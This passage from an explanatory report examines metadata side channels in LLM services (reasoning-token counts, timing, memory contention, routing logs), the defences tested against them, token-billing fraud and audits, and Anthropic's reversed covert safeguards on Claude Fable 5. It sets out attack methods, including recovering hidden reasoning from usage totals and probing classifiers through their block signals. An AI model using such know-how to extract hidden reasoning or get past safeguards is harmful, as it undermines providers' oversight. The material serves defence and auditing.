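Removing the reasoning token count seemed to prevent two-thirds of the successful attacks, but about half of that benefit disappeared when the attacker adapted. The service still reported total token usage, so the attacker could estimate the tokens in the input and visible answer and subtract them from the total to get the reasoning count.

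With all usage data removed, the attack's success rate was between 12% and 15%, depending on how the attacker chose among several recovered texts. The attacker did not try to estimate the length in other ways, but on a commercial service the response time and the size of the encrypted reasoning would both help with this. Removing usage data may therefore help less than the table suggests, unless the provider also hides those measures.

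The results for changed counts assume an attacker who treats the false count as the true one. An attacker who knew that the error was always between 20% and 30% could infer from a reported count of 1,000 that the true count was either between 769 and 833 or between 1,250 and 1,429. Both ranges are fairly narrow, so the attacker could check a recovered text against each. The attacker could also use the total usage or the bill if the provider did not change those to match.

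The differences among the weaker defences are also uncertain. With 300 attempts, a success rate of 15% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The results do not establish that changing the count by 30% protects better than changing it by 10%, or that either protects better than removing it.

The most effective practical defence was a standing instruction not to reveal the reasoning, which left the metadata unchanged. It cut the attack's success rate to 5.0%. An adaptive attacker succeeded 9.7% of the time on average, with a rate of 29% on DeepSeek and zero on the other two models. Deleting the reasoning from the model's context stopped the attack completely, but Qu and colleagues consider this impractical because models need their earlier reasoning to continue a task. The reasoning token count therefore seems to help an attacker extract hidden reasoning, but hiding or altering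 the count seems a poor main defence against extraction.

### Asking for answers of the same length

A developer can try to remove a length signal by telling the model how much to write. Zhang and colleagues tested this on classification, where an attacker can try to infer the class from the length of the explanation. They changed the instruction from "Provide an explanation" to "Provide a 60-word explanation" and gave the attacker exact token counts. In all three tasks they used, the explanations for one class were much longer, and the examples in the prompt exaggerated the difference.

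On GPT-4o, the attack's success rate fell from 88.2% to 61.9%, where guessing would give 50%. On Gemma2-9B, it rose slightly, from 79.3% to 80.3%. The instruction adds almost no overhead, but a developer would have to test it on each model. It also applies only to the visible explanation, so a reasoning model could write 60 words for both classes and still reason longer about one than the other.

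For translation, where the language largely determines the number of tokens, Zhang and colleagues propose delaying every response to match the slowest language. The average delay would be about 13% on two of their models but 93% on the third, which needs about twice as many tokens for Korean as for other languages. An eavesdropper can also see how many bytes the translation contains, so the service would have to pad the text by 67% to 108% as well. Zhang and colleagues calculated these figures and did not run their attack against padded translations.

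### Separating tenants on shared hardware

The attack on shared GPU servers needs a different kind of defence because the attacker observes a slowdown in its own memory reads and never sees the victim's traffic. Song and colleagues trace that slowdown to the memory controller, which handles access to main memory, so a cloud company can put customers who don't trust each other on separate controllers.

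Song and colleagues tested this defence on a server with two processor sockets. Artificial activity on the same controller lengthened the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds, from a baseline of 845. The same activity on the other controller lengthened them by 0.3 nanoseconds. The result was almost the same with the attacker on the other socket. This is the clearest result of any defence here, and even a smarter attacker would have very little signal. The cloud company must know how its machines are wired and avoid some combinations of customers. Song and colleagues did not measure this overhead.

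If the customers have to share a controller, the victim's software can disguise how much memory it uses by touching the same amount whatever it is doing. Song and colleagues call this footprint flattening. They tested whether an attacker could distinguish a small memory footprint from a large one. The attacker's balanced accuracy was 0.96 without the defence. For an attacker who retrained on defended activity, it fell to 0.70 when the software padded its footprint to 64 MiB and 0.47 at 256 MiB. The last figure has a 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.56, so it is consistent with guessing.

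However, the refusal attack depends on how long the memory activity lasts. A model that touches 256 MiB throughout a short refusal and then stops would still reveal that the response was short. The software would have to continue the dummy activity until a longer answer would have finished. Song and colleagues did not test flattening against the refusal attack or claim that it has low overhead, since the victim has to keep using memory bandwidth for data it doesn't need.

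### Equalising routing decisions

To stop routing logs from revealing the topic of a request, Chen tested a defence called routing parity, which gives each sensitive category its own cut-off. The router adjusts the cut-offs so that it sends the same share of requests to the strong model in each category as it does for ordinary requests of similar length.

In tests of RouteLLM on real chat requests, parity reduced the gap for medical requests from 33 percentage points to 0.1 when the router had perfect labels for which requests were medical. When a lightweight classifier supplied the labels, the gap was still 15 points. These figures are uncertain because they rely on the same questionable medical labels as Chen's other results.

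Chen used RouterBench, a collection of 36,497 prompts with known results for each model, to measure how parity affects answer quality. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points and costs fell by 2% to 4%.

| Router | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Largest gap before | Largest gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM | 64.0% | 63.8% | 42 points | 6 points |
| notdiamond-0001 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 34 points | 2 points |
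| Hypothetical perfect router, GPT-4 or Mixtral | 82.1% | 82.1% | 11 points | 3 points |

The RouteLLM row is weak evidence that parity barely lowers quality, because that router did 1.3 points worse than choosing models at random with the same budget and so had little quality to lose. The hypothetical perfect router is a better test, since it always predicts correctly which model will do better, and parity barely lowered its quality either.

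Parity has to apply to each category separately. When Chen treated four sensitive subjects as one group, RouteLLM's gap for medical questions went from −24 points to +14, while the gap for psychology shrank from −42 points to −14. Combining the categories of OpenAI's moderation classifier caused a similar problem. RouteLLM sends sexual requests to the strong model more often than usual and harassment less often, so the two partly cancelled out. The gap for harassment shrank from 32 points to 9, but the gap for self-harm only shrank from 24 to 22. Parity for harassment alone reduced its gap to 1 point, which is the closest any of these tests comes to hiding a safety classifier's verdict.

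Parity protects a single request better than it protects a user who sends many. After 20 requests, an administrator could distinguish users who often asked medical questions from other users with an AUC of 0.72 without a defence and 0.60 with parity and perfect labels. Keeping the same model for a whole conversation reduced the AUC only to 0.69.

Chen also tested a rule that sends one request in every pair to each model, so that each user gets exactly half of their answers from the strong model. An attacker then learns nothing from the number of strong-model answers after an even number of requests, and one who read the full log but ignored the order had an AUC of only 0.53. But the router still chooses freely for the first request of each pair, and an attacker who looked only at those choices reached an AUC of 0.73, about as good as with no defence. By the router's own estimates, the rule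 also removed most of the benefit of choosing between models.

A provider could not easily use parity to hide a safety fallback. Parity would require the fallback model to be equally common among blocked and harmless requests. The provider would have to send many harmless requests to a less capable model, or defeat the purpose of the block by answering blocked requests with the original model.

### The defences compared

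The measures in the table differ, so each number shows how much a defence changed the attack it was tested against, but readers cannot use the numbers to rank the defences.

| Defence | Channel covered | Channel left open | Leakage after the defence | Cost | Adaptive attacker tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding of streamed text | Size of each piece | Timing and total length | Average precision 92.9%, from 97.5% | Small amount of bandwidth | Partly; classifier apparently retrained |
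| Batching five tokens | Size and timing of single tokens | Total length | Average precision 94.8%, from 98.2% | Text arrives in larger steps | Partly; classifier apparently retrained |
| Packet injection | Size and timing of packets | Total duration | Average precision 93.3%, from 98.1% | Two to three times the traffic | Partly; classifier apparently retrained |
| Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes | Packet size | Timing and number of packets | Accuracy 2%, same as guessing | 230 times the text | Sizes leave nothing to adapt to |
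| Removing the reasoning-token count | The count | Total usage, price, time, encrypted block | Success 30.3%, from 46.0% | Customers lose the count | Yes |
| Removing all usage data | All token counts | Time, encrypted block | Success 12–15%, from 46.0% | Customers cannot check their usage | No |
| Changing the count | The exact count | Total usage, price, time, encrypted block | Success 13–17%, from 46.0% | Customers get false counts | No |
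| Asking for 60 words | Length of the visible answer | Hidden reasoning | Success 61.9%, from 88.2%, on GPT-4o; no benefit on Gemma2 | Less freedom in the answer | No |
| Separate memory controllers | Contention for memory | Other shared hardware | Delay of 0.3 ns, from 336 ns | Limits on where customers can run | No, but little signal remains |
| Footprint flattening | Amount of memory touched | Duration of activity | Balanced accuracy 0.47, from 0.96 | 256 MiB in constant use; effect on speed unknown | Yes |
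| Routing parity for each category | Model chosen for a request | A user's pattern over many requests | Largest gap 6 points, from 42, with RouteLLM | At most 0.2 points of accuracy; needs accurate labels | No |
| Exact half of requests to each model | Number of strong-model answers | Order of entries in the log | AUC 0.73, from 0.74, using the order | Most of the router's expected benefit | Yes |

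## What hiding metadata costs customers, auditors and researchers

Most people who look at token counts and refusal reasons do so for ordinary reasons, and a defence that removes or blurs these fields affects them too. Paying customers perhaps have the strongest claim to the reasoning-token count, because it is their only breakdown of a charge for text they can't read.

### Why a provider might over-report

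Hidden reasoning can account for most of a customer's bill. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang et al., 2025) found that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. It cites a single run of OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI reasoning tests that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. If a provider had fabricated 10% of those tokens, the customer would have overpaid by about $6,700 and the answers would have looked the same.

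*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) analyses per-token billing as a principal-agent problem, in which one party pays another for work it can't observe. The provider's income depends on the number of tokens it reports. Even when customers can see the text, a provider can overstate the count somewhat, because the same word can be one token or several and the provider can report the longer version.

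If a provider published the probabilities that its model gave to each next token, over-reporting tokens would be harder, because an implausible split of the text into tokens would stand out. The paper proves that a provider can't expect to find the longest plausible split efficiently. But a quick approximate method finds plausible splits that are longer than the true one, and it earns more than it costs to run, so the provider still has an incentive to over-report.

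This work shows that over-reporting is possible and profitable, but it does not show that the large providers do it. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about resellers, citing audits that found billing errors of up to 62.8% at commercial gateways, which pass requests on to other companies' models.

### Auditing text that the auditor may not read

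CoIn is an attempt to check the reasoning token count without revealing the reasoning. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks. With a model that the auditor chooses, it converts each token and block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each token's data and combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left. The provider gives this last hash to the auditor and can't change any token afterwards without changing the hash.

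If a customer disputes a bill, the auditor requests a sample of the embeddings and checks that they lead to the same final hash. To catch filler, two small neural networks then test whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer.

Sun and colleagues report that CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts while exposing less than 40% of the embeddings and less than 4% of the tokens. When the provider forged only 10% of the tokens, CoIn detected the forgery 40.1% of the time. If the audits were independent, a customer who disputed five such bills would have a 92% chance of at least one detection, but repeated audits also increase the chance of a false accusation.

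*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) introduced PALACE, which requires less from the provider. It trains a model to estimate the number of hidden tokens from the prompt and the answer, and flags any bill whose token count is far from the estimate. The provider has to release a small set of examples for training.

PALACE can estimate the length of the reasoning only to the extent that the prompt and answer reveal it. Any safety leak would come from what they don't reveal about the length. The estimate is therefore least able to replace the actual count where the count is most informative to an attacker.

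In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a dishonest provider could over-report without failing these audits. They also tested a statistical auditor that looks for inconsistencies in the reported counts when the customer can read the full reasoning.

| Audit | What the provider supplies | Over-reporting that escaped detection |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | A commitment to the reasoning, and samples of its embeddings | 1,469% on average |
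| PALACE | Training examples, and the answer itself | 30% by rewording answers; 247% by corrupting the training examples |
| Statistical auditor | The full reasoning text and the reported counts | 51% |

An over-report of 1,469% would turn a correct $100 charge into about $1,569. CoIn fails because it checks whether the reasoning looks relevant to the answer, and text can look relevant even if the model never generated it for that request. Hoque and colleagues trace all three failures to a "trust paradox", in which the auditor relies on evidence from the provider being audited. They conclude that reliable audits need evidence that the provider doesn't control, such as attestations from trusted hardware, cryptographic proofs or results from a third party that reruns the request.

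A provider can also report an accurate count but make the model write more. Chen and colleagues tried five ways to do this on open-weight models. Each made the average answer more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points on average. To detect the practice, they send a question twice, the second time with added text that encourages a longer answer. A service that already lengthens its answers has less room to lengthen them further, so the second answer grows by less than it otherwise would.

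On four models, this test had an average detection score of 85.1% and a false-positive rate below 2%. It flagged 7 of 15 commercial services. With that false-positive rate, testing 15 honest services would produce fewer than 0.3 false alarms on average, so chance is unlikely to explain all seven flags. But Chen and colleagues' definition covers any undisclosed change that lengthens answers, including one meant to improve them, so a flag does not prove fraud. The test also applies only to visible output.

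### What rounding does to an audit

An attacker looking for near-refusals and an auditor looking for overcharging both have to detect a shift in token counts. In the earlier example, the model typically reasoned for 640 tokens when it nearly refused and 500 when refusal never came up. A provider that exaggerated every count by 28% would produce the same shift. If reporting counts in six buckets means that the attacker needs about three times as many responses, an auditor who knows what the counts should be also needs about three times as many.

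Rounding can also make a small lie more profitable. Suppose a provider rounds reasoning token counts up to bucket limits, two of which are 4,096 and 8,192, and bills for the rounded number. A response that takes 4,000 reasoning tokens should be billed as 4,096. If the provider claims the model used 4,100, an exaggeration of 2.5%, it can bill for 8,192, which doubles the charge.

Deliberately false counts cause a worse problem. If a provider announces that its figures may be wrong by up to 30%, a customer who finds a 20% discrepancy has no grounds for complaint.

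### Runaway costs and false alarms

Developers also use token counts to detect problems. Chen and colleagues list twelve published methods of making a model generate more text than necessary, half of which leave the answer about as useful as before. A developer whose app processes other people's documents could run into such an input and see nothing unusual in the answers, but the token count would reveal the problem well before the monthly bill.

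A coarse count, such as one rounded up to the next power of two, is often enough to detect a large increase in reasoning. If an input raises the reasoning from 1,000 tokens to 8,000, the rounded count goes from 1,024 to 8,192. A gradual increase from 2,500 to 3,250 would go unnoticed because both round up to 4,096.

When a safeguard blocks a harmless question, the refusal category matters more than the count. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was sent to a weaker model. A developer who sees the label "bio" on a harmless health question knows which safeguard to complain about.

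In August, an update reduced these fallbacks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic credits rewritten rules, expert advice and retraining, and asks users for more feedback, but does not say how much users' complaints contributed.

### The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the launch post described classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Requests that triggered one of them would go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised to tell the user each time. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the post left out a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic disclosed only in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document.

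Anthropic has since replaced the original passage, but Willison quoted it at the time. It concerned requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the infrastructure for training large models or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer them, but Anthropic would make it less effective by methods such as changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations and adjusting a small number of its parameters. The safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

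Some accounts of this are wrong. Tech Jacks Solutions calls the hidden safeguard a silent fallback to Opus 4.8, and WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026) says it targeted distillation. But the original passage rules out a fallback and lists distillation among the visible safeguards. The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also confirms that the first version changed the model's capabilities while it was running.

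Anthropic had disclosed the policy but hidden each decision from the person who sent the request. The same model answered and didn't refuse, so neither the model's name nor the stop reason would have shown that an answer had been weakened. An exact input token count might have revealed a longer prompt, but only if it included the added text.

Critics immediately objected to the secrecy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, calling it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's.

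Anthropic reversed the policy late on 10 June, the day after the release. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for the refusal. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe visible ones, so these have to be robust, which takes time. It said invisible safeguards can be narrower, which had allowed it to release the model quickly "with very few false positives". The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might now see more false positives.

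There was little time to see how well the visible version worked. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning of a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

### The cases for secrecy and disclosure

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives a stronger security argument for the safeguards' silence than Anthropic did, although its author opposed the policy. Automated attacks on safeguards often send many versions of a request and use the result of each to choose the next. The UK AI Security Institute has published one such method, which got past Anthropic's classifiers using only whether they had flagged each attempt. If the service never reveals whether it flagged a request, the attacker has to judge whether the code it returns is slightly worse than it should be, which takes skill and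 time and is hard to automate.

Secrecy might also benefit honest users. If attackers can probe a classifier, the provider has to block a wide margin of requests around the dangerous ones, including some that are harmless. A hidden classifier can have a narrower margin, so on this view, hiding the verdict from the 0.03% spares a larger number of people from being blocked by mistake.

An honest user in that 0.03% is worse off than someone who receives a refusal. A researcher whose experiment fails can't tell whether the idea was bad or the safeguard had made the model's help worse. They also can't report the classifier's mistake, so the provider loses the information it needs to correct the classifier and much of the pressure to do so. The provider could gradually extend the safeguard to other subjects, and outsiders might only notice that the model seemed a little worse. The author and several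 friends who worked on AI safety hesitated to use Fable 5 at all because they couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard.

It is unclear how well secrecy would have worked against a serious competitor. One reader commented that a well-funded laboratory would learn to recognise the weakened answers within hours. Another replied that someone who has never seen the model at full strength has nothing to compare those answers with. The author also wondered why, if secrecy is more secure, Anthropic didn't use it for biology and cybersecurity, where the potential harm seems greater.

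The case for hiding a classifier's score is much stronger than the case for hiding its verdict. An attacker could use the score to improve a request with every attempt, while a customer whose request was wrongly blocked mainly needs to know that it was blocked and which policy area it concerned. Attackers can also use the verdict, as the UK institute's method shows, but if it is hidden, every user has to doubt every answer.

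### What fallback did to independent tests

Even visible fallbacks made Fable 5 hard to test, because independent researchers had to work out which model had answered. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, testers handled this differently. Artificial Analysis published a single score that included the fallback answers from Opus 4.8, which handled about 8% of the tasks in its index. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with the fallback answers and one that counted each refusal as a failure.

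Fallback hardly changed Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index, which was 75.14% with it and 74.92% without. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback, which put it second, and 55.56% without, which put it 94th. Readers who saw only the overall index could not have known how often the safeguards intervened on science questions.

On Agents' Last Exam, which tests long tasks, the safeguards affected about 35% of tasks, sometimes partway through. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. These two groups contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the difference between the models. A fairer comparison uses only the tasks Fable 5 completed alone, on which Opus 4.8 scored 15.8%.

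Anthropic found a similar effect in its own tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials and scored 84.3%. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 88.0%, and Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%. Fallback therefore removed most of the stronger model's advantage over Opus 4.8 on this test.

Testers could make these comparisons only because the service recorded each switch. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, put the record in a separate log event instead of the answer, so testers who used it had to search the logs. Under the original policy for AI development, there would have been no switch to find. That policy would have affected 0.03% of traffic, so most benchmark scores would have barely changed. But a benchmark on building training systems could have consisted almost entirely of affected requests, and whoever ran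 it would have published the result as Fable 5's real ability.

### Compromises

A provider could withhold exact counts for single responses and report an exact total later, which would suit an auditor much better than an attacker. In the example where responses typically take 500 tokens and one standard deviation is a factor of 1.65, random variation changes the total for 10,000 responses by only about 0.5%. An auditor who knew the average under honest billing could detect overcharging of 2%. But if the model nearly refused one request and reasoned for an extra 140 tokens, an attacker could not detect this from the total, because random variation changes it by about 30,000 tokens.

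The attacker could fill the whole batch with copies of one request and divide the total by 10,000. That would give a very accurate average, but each reading would take 10,000 requests instead of the 25 in the earlier example. The provider would have to enforce the minimum batch size, because otherwise an attacker could send a single request and wait for the total. A small customer who sends 100 requests a day would then wait 100 days for an exact figure, and the provider couldn't let the account balance reveal it sooner.

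Coarse counts for each response would fill part of that gap. They arrive immediately and are precise enough to catch runaway costs, and if the provider bills from the exact total, the customer doesn't pay for tokens added by rounding. Coarse counts and exact totals work better together than either does alone, but they wouldn't stop an attack like Green's, and they protect little unless the provider also disguises the response time.

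Giving accredited auditors full records would avoid most of these losses of detail. An auditor with access to the model could rerun a sample of requests and compare average lengths with the bills, providing the kind of independent evidence that Hoque and colleagues recommend. Government access for safety testing is a partial precedent, although it does not cover billing. Anthropic has promised US government partners early access to new models and their safeguards, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested both the old and new cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.

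The main drawback is that the auditor would hold sensitive material, including reasoning that competitors want and prompts that customers consider private. Some customers don't even want the provider to keep copies of their prompts. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, which would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

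A provider could show the refusal category to customers whose identity it has checked, and tell other customers only that a classifier had blocked the request. Anthropic already runs a verification programme that gives life science professionals less restrictive biology safeguards, so the necessary checks exist. Verified developers could report false alarms by category, and everyone would benefit from the corrections.

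However, the label usually adds little for someone who knows what they asked, so withholding it would barely hinder an attacker. It would also make false alarms harder to fix for small developers, who are the least likely to apply for verification. As long as the price of an early block depends on the category, the price can still reveal information that withholding the label is meant to hide. Keeping the labels available to everyone seems better unless evidence appears that attackers gain much from them.

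Cryptographic proof more directly addresses whether tokens are counted honestly. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenProv, a system for AI agents whose requests reach several providers through a broker. The bill for these requests can count a genuine receipt twice or leave one out. In TokenProv, the provider signs a receipt for each request it accepts. With signed receipts, the service ran at 94.4% to 107.4% of its normal speed across five models, which suggests little or no slowdown. Processing outside the model took 54 to 66 milliseconds per request, a small addition to several seconds of reasoning.

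A signature shows who issued a figure but not whether it is true. To establish that, TokenProv can use trusted hardware, which certifies what program it ran, or have the provider commit to evidence at the time and produce a proof only if audited. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) similarly notes that a commitment supports a later audit but doesn't establish that the provider ran the model faithfully.

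A provider could in principle prove a rounded count too. Cryptographic methods can prove that a hidden number lies within a certain range, for example that a count was between 4,097 and 8,192, without revealing that it was 5,000. The customer could then trust the rounded figure, and an attacker would learn only the range. But no proof of the count can show that the tokens were worth generating. A provider could make its model write ten times as much as necessary, as Chen and colleagues did in their experiments, and still prove that every token was real.
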